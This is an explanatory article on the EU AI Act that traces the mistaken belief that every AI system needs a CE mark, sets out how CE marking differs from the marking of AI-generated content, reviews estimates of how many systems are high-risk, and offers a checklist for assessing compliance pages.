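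Adding a mark as a precaution is also an error. Article 30 of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 allows the mark only on products for which EU law provides it, and the AI Act does not provide it for an ordinary spam filter. Article 30 also requires member states to act against improper use and to set penalties, which can include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

An unwarranted mark might also lead to a fine under Article 99 of the AI Act, but this is less certain. The article's main list of offences covers the duties of providers of high-risk systems, and the maker of a spam filter is not such a provider. The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, which could include Article 48.

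Under the reading of Article 113 given above, the CV-screening tool will not yet be legally high-risk in December 2026. Marking it then would also be premature if the AI Act were the only reason for the mark, but the company can already prepare its documentation and test the tool against the requirements.

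## Where the misconception comes from, and how to check a compliance page

Published statements that every AI system needs a CE mark are rare. Most law firms and compliance companies that write about the mark say it applies only to high-risk systems. 24hour-AR's *EU AI Act guide* (2026) says the Act requires CE marking "for high-risk AI systems". Compliance Gate's *AI Act (Artificial Intelligence Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the mark among the additional requirements for those systems. The misconception seems to come mostly from loose wording and from readers combining correct statements about different parts of the law.

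### Wording that suggests the claim

*EU AI Act*, an undated plain-English guide, comes closest to stating outright that every AI system needs a CE mark. It describes a provider as someone who "Develops and places an AI system on the market", then lists the provider's obligations, including conformity assessment and CE marking. Anyone who develops and sells a spam filter fits that description. The guide's timeline treats high-risk systems separately, so a careful reader could still work out that only those systems need the mark.

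In an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, Löbeth (2024) writes that "in principle" providers must put their systems through a conformity assessment. The next sentence is about high-risk systems and cites Article 16, which applies only to them.

Roschier's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page by another law firm, describes the rules as "applicable to all AI systems" from European providers, which is roughly true of the Act's scope but not of its duties. It also says that high-risk systems "may" bear the CE mark, but the provider must affix it. The European Commission (2025) is more careful about scope in its online answers, which say the Act "does not apply to all AI solutions", only to those that meet its definitions.

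ComplexDiscovery's *The Gatekeeper's Key*, from early 2026, says that without a successful conformity assessment, "even an innovative algorithm is legally inert" in the EU. The article is about high-risk systems, but if someone quoted that sentence alone, it would seem to apply to every AI system.

The Act's own definition of CE marking can be misread in the same way. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition refers to "an AI system", and readers have to look up the requirements it mentions to see that they apply only to high-risk systems.

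### Headlines without "high-risk"

In 2021, Taylor Wessing published an article on the Commission's proposal whose title leaves out "high-risk". The opening lines mention safety rules for "AI products" and a CE mark for "potentially risky" systems. Further down, Taylor Wessing writes that only high-risk systems would need the mark and that the "vast majority" of AI is expected to carry minimal risk.

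Modulos, which sells AI governance software, subtitled its 2025 post *The CE Mark Cliff* "Why Waiting Until 2026 Will Kill Your AI Product". The first paragraph refers to high-risk systems, but a heading soon afterwards reads "No CE Mark = No Market Access". Modulos also tells readers they are "likely covered" if their AI "makes or influences decisions about people or critical systems". Annex III is much narrower. For example, a system that decides which customers get a discount code makes decisions about people, but Annex III doesn't list it.

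Writers can easily keep the qualification "high-risk" in a headline. *EU AI Act compliance* (Hackett, 2026), an article for an electronics trade magazine, has "high-risk AI systems" in its subtitle.

Some of these publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. 24hour-AR helps non-EU businesses with market access, and Modulos ends its post by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Both have more potential customers if more companies think the high-risk rules apply to them. That is a reason to check what they write, but it isn't evidence that they mislead anyone, and both state the basic rule correctly. There may also be fewer guides for businesses that need no mark, because those businesses have little to buy and few firms have a commercial reason to write for them.

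### Product safety law, stretched to all AI

The AI Act sets product requirements only for high-risk systems, and the CE mark comes with those requirements. People may assume that every AI system needs the mark, as toys do, because lawyers describe the Act, with good reason, as product safety law. Löbeth explains that it extends the New Legislative Framework, the EU's 2008 model for product rules, from physical goods to AI. But toys need the mark because toy safety law sets requirements for toys in general.

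Even a careful writer can be unclear about which AI systems need a CE mark. *What the EU AI Act Actually Is* (Hamamoto, 2026) includes a table for exporters that compares the Act with export control. One row covers whether the AI is prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. The next lists conformity assessment and CE marking as steps for companies whose AI is "caught". Taken literally, this would include every chatbot, although the rest of the article ties the mark to the high-risk rules.

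### CE marking and the marking of AI-generated content

A second marking duty in the Act began in August 2026. Under Article 50, providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported the change two days before it took effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) refers to clear labels and "machine-readable markings".

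Someone who reads quickly could turn "AI content needs a marking" into "AI needs the marking". The Act's wording doesn't help, because Article 48 also lets providers supply a digital CE mark through a "machine-readable code". The two marks have little else in common:

| | CE marking (Article 48) | Content marking (Article 50(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| What carries it? | The AI system | The images, audio, video or text that the system generates |
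| What does it mean? | The provider declares that the system meets the legal requirements | AI generated or manipulated the content |
| Which systems does it concern? | High-risk systems | Systems that generate synthetic content, whether or not they are high-risk |
| When does the duty start? | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

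An image generator therefore has to mark its images as AI-generated, but it normally doesn't need a CE mark under the Act. A CV-screening tool that only ranks applicants will need a CE mark, and the content-marking rule doesn't affect it because it produces no synthetic content.

The recent deadline for marking AI output may add to the confusion. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, warns that providers of older generative systems must mark their output from 2 December 2026 or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Leaving off a required CE mark carries the same maximum fine. A December 2026 headline about a new duty to "mark" AI can therefore be accurate, even though the duty to affix the CE mark is still a year away.

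### Leftovers from earlier versions

The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 suggested a voluntary quality label for AI that was not high-risk. Providers could have earned it by meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, or similar ones. The label was separate from the CE mark, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had voluntary codes of conduct instead. The idea of an official label on ordinary AI could have contributed to the misconception, but there is no clear evidence that it did, and Modulos, Löbeth and ComplexDiscovery do not mention the label.

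The 2021 proposal has left more visible traces. Its numbering differs from that of the final Act, and some pages still use the old numbers:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CE marking | Article 49 | Article 48 |
| Registration in the EU database | Article 51 | Article 49 |
| Monitoring after launch | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| List of product laws | Annex II | Annex I |

*CE marking (AI)*, a glossary entry from the software company Scrut, correctly limits the mark to high-risk systems but cites Article 49, which covers registration in the current Act. A reader who looks it up may think that registering a system is the same as marking it. ComplexDiscovery cites Article 61 for monitoring. It also gives a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover for failures in data governance and transparency, but the adopted Act has no fine at that level.

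Other pages were accurate when published but are now out of date. In August 2025, Modulos said there would be "no extensions" and quoted the Commission's July statement that there was "no stop the clock". Less than a year later, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules.

24hour-AR last updated its guide on 24 July 2026, three days before the amendments took effect. The guide has the new dates but still uses the example of a Korean manufacturer needing an AI Act representative for AI in industrial machinery. That duty no longer applies to the manufacturer's system because machinery is now in Section B.

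### Related myths

GDPR Register's *Top 5 Myths About the EU AI Act*, apparently from summer 2025, lists "All AI products are high risk" as a myth and explains that only specific uses are high-risk. This myth is the closest to the CE mark claim, because if all AI products were high-risk, most AI systems would need the mark. Krete Paal, the company's chief executive, describes "anxious questions and exaggerated interpretations" in Estonia and elsewhere, and reports that some people wondered whether the Act bans AI altogether.

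Hamamoto corrects the belief that the Act covers every company that exports to Europe. A company that exports steel or fasteners with no AI in them is outside the Act, however much it sells there. But a company with no office or physical sales in the EU can be covered if customers there use its AI's output, such as predictions of when a machine will fail. Hamamoto thinks the myth spread because companies saw the maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover, which is for prohibited practices, and prepared for the worst.

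Companies do not have to register every AI tool, contrary to another myth. An ordinary spam filter needs neither registration nor a CE mark, because its use is not listed in Annex III.

### How many systems are high-risk?

Some accounts say the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no duties under the Act. The figure appears to come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, quotes that assessment as estimating that "only 5% to 15%" of AI applications would be high-risk. If that is the source, 85% is the minimum share that would not be high-risk. That share can include chatbots and image generators with transparency duties, so it isn't the share with no duties.

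The estimate is also more than five years old. The Commission made it before ChatGPT existed and before legislators had settled the high-risk rules, and the appliedAI Institute knows of no systematic attempt to check the forecast since the Act was published. But the official view is still that most systems are low-risk. EOC's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, which appears to repeat the Commission's announcement of August 2024, puts most AI systems, including spam filters and recommender systems, in the class with no obligations.

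A German study, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), gave a higher and much less certain figure. It applied the draft rules to more than 100 AI systems used in business functions and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also uses an analysis from 2023, and the institute warns that that analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption and that most of the systems came from industry.

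The appliedAI Institute's newer study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, covers 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of AI. A language model helped to classify each use from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. Among the 559 start-ups that the researchers could classify:

- 25.4% had at least one high-risk use;
- 26.3% had transparency duties but no high-risk use;
- 48.3% had only low-risk uses.

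The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies by their riskiest use. This difference weakens the institute's conclusion that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6% of all the uses in the study. The real share could be well above that, but the 25.4% figure doesn't show that a quarter of AI systems are high-risk.

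The study also predates the July amendments, which changed the dates and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The narrower definition could reduce the number of high-risk systems in products. The institute had expected the amendments to change the dates but not the classification rules.

Companies' own expectations are higher still. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, reports a summer 2025 telephone survey of 604 German companies with at least 20 employees. Of the 138 that thought the Act affected them, 70% expected to have at least one high-risk system and 2% expected none. The rest didn't know or didn't answer.

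Some of these companies may be right, since a company with a high-risk system is more likely to know that the Act affects it. But the 2% figure suggests that many treat "covered by the Act" and "high-risk" as almost the same thing. Nearly all of the affected companies also described themselves as users of AI. Only 1% of the full sample described themselves as providers, the companies that would have to affix the mark.

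### A checklist for compliance pages

The table below applies seven checks to *CE Marking (EU AI Act)*, an undated page from a compliance specialist.

| Check | Current law | What the page has |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the mark? | Only high-risk AI systems | Correct |
| Are the references up to date? | Article 48 for the mark, Annex I for product laws | Article 49 and Annex II, both from the 2021 proposal |
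| When does the duty start? | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No date; the mark "is mandatory" |
| Does it include machinery? | No, since July 2026 machinery law alone governs the mark on machines | Machinery is one of its examples |
| Does every system need a notified body? | No, most Annex III systems use self-assessment | Correct, although its only example involves a notified body |
| What is the maximum fine for a missing mark? | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €35 million or 7%, the maximum for prohibited practices |
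| Does it confuse CE marking with content marking? | They are separate duties | No |

The page is right about who needs the mark but much less reliable on the details. A company that makes a CV-screening tool would correctly learn that the tool needs one, but might think the company was already breaking the law and could face a fine more than twice the real maximum. The company could check the dates in the European Parliament's briefing, updated on 21 October 2026. To check the other details, it needs a copy of the Act that includes the July amendments.
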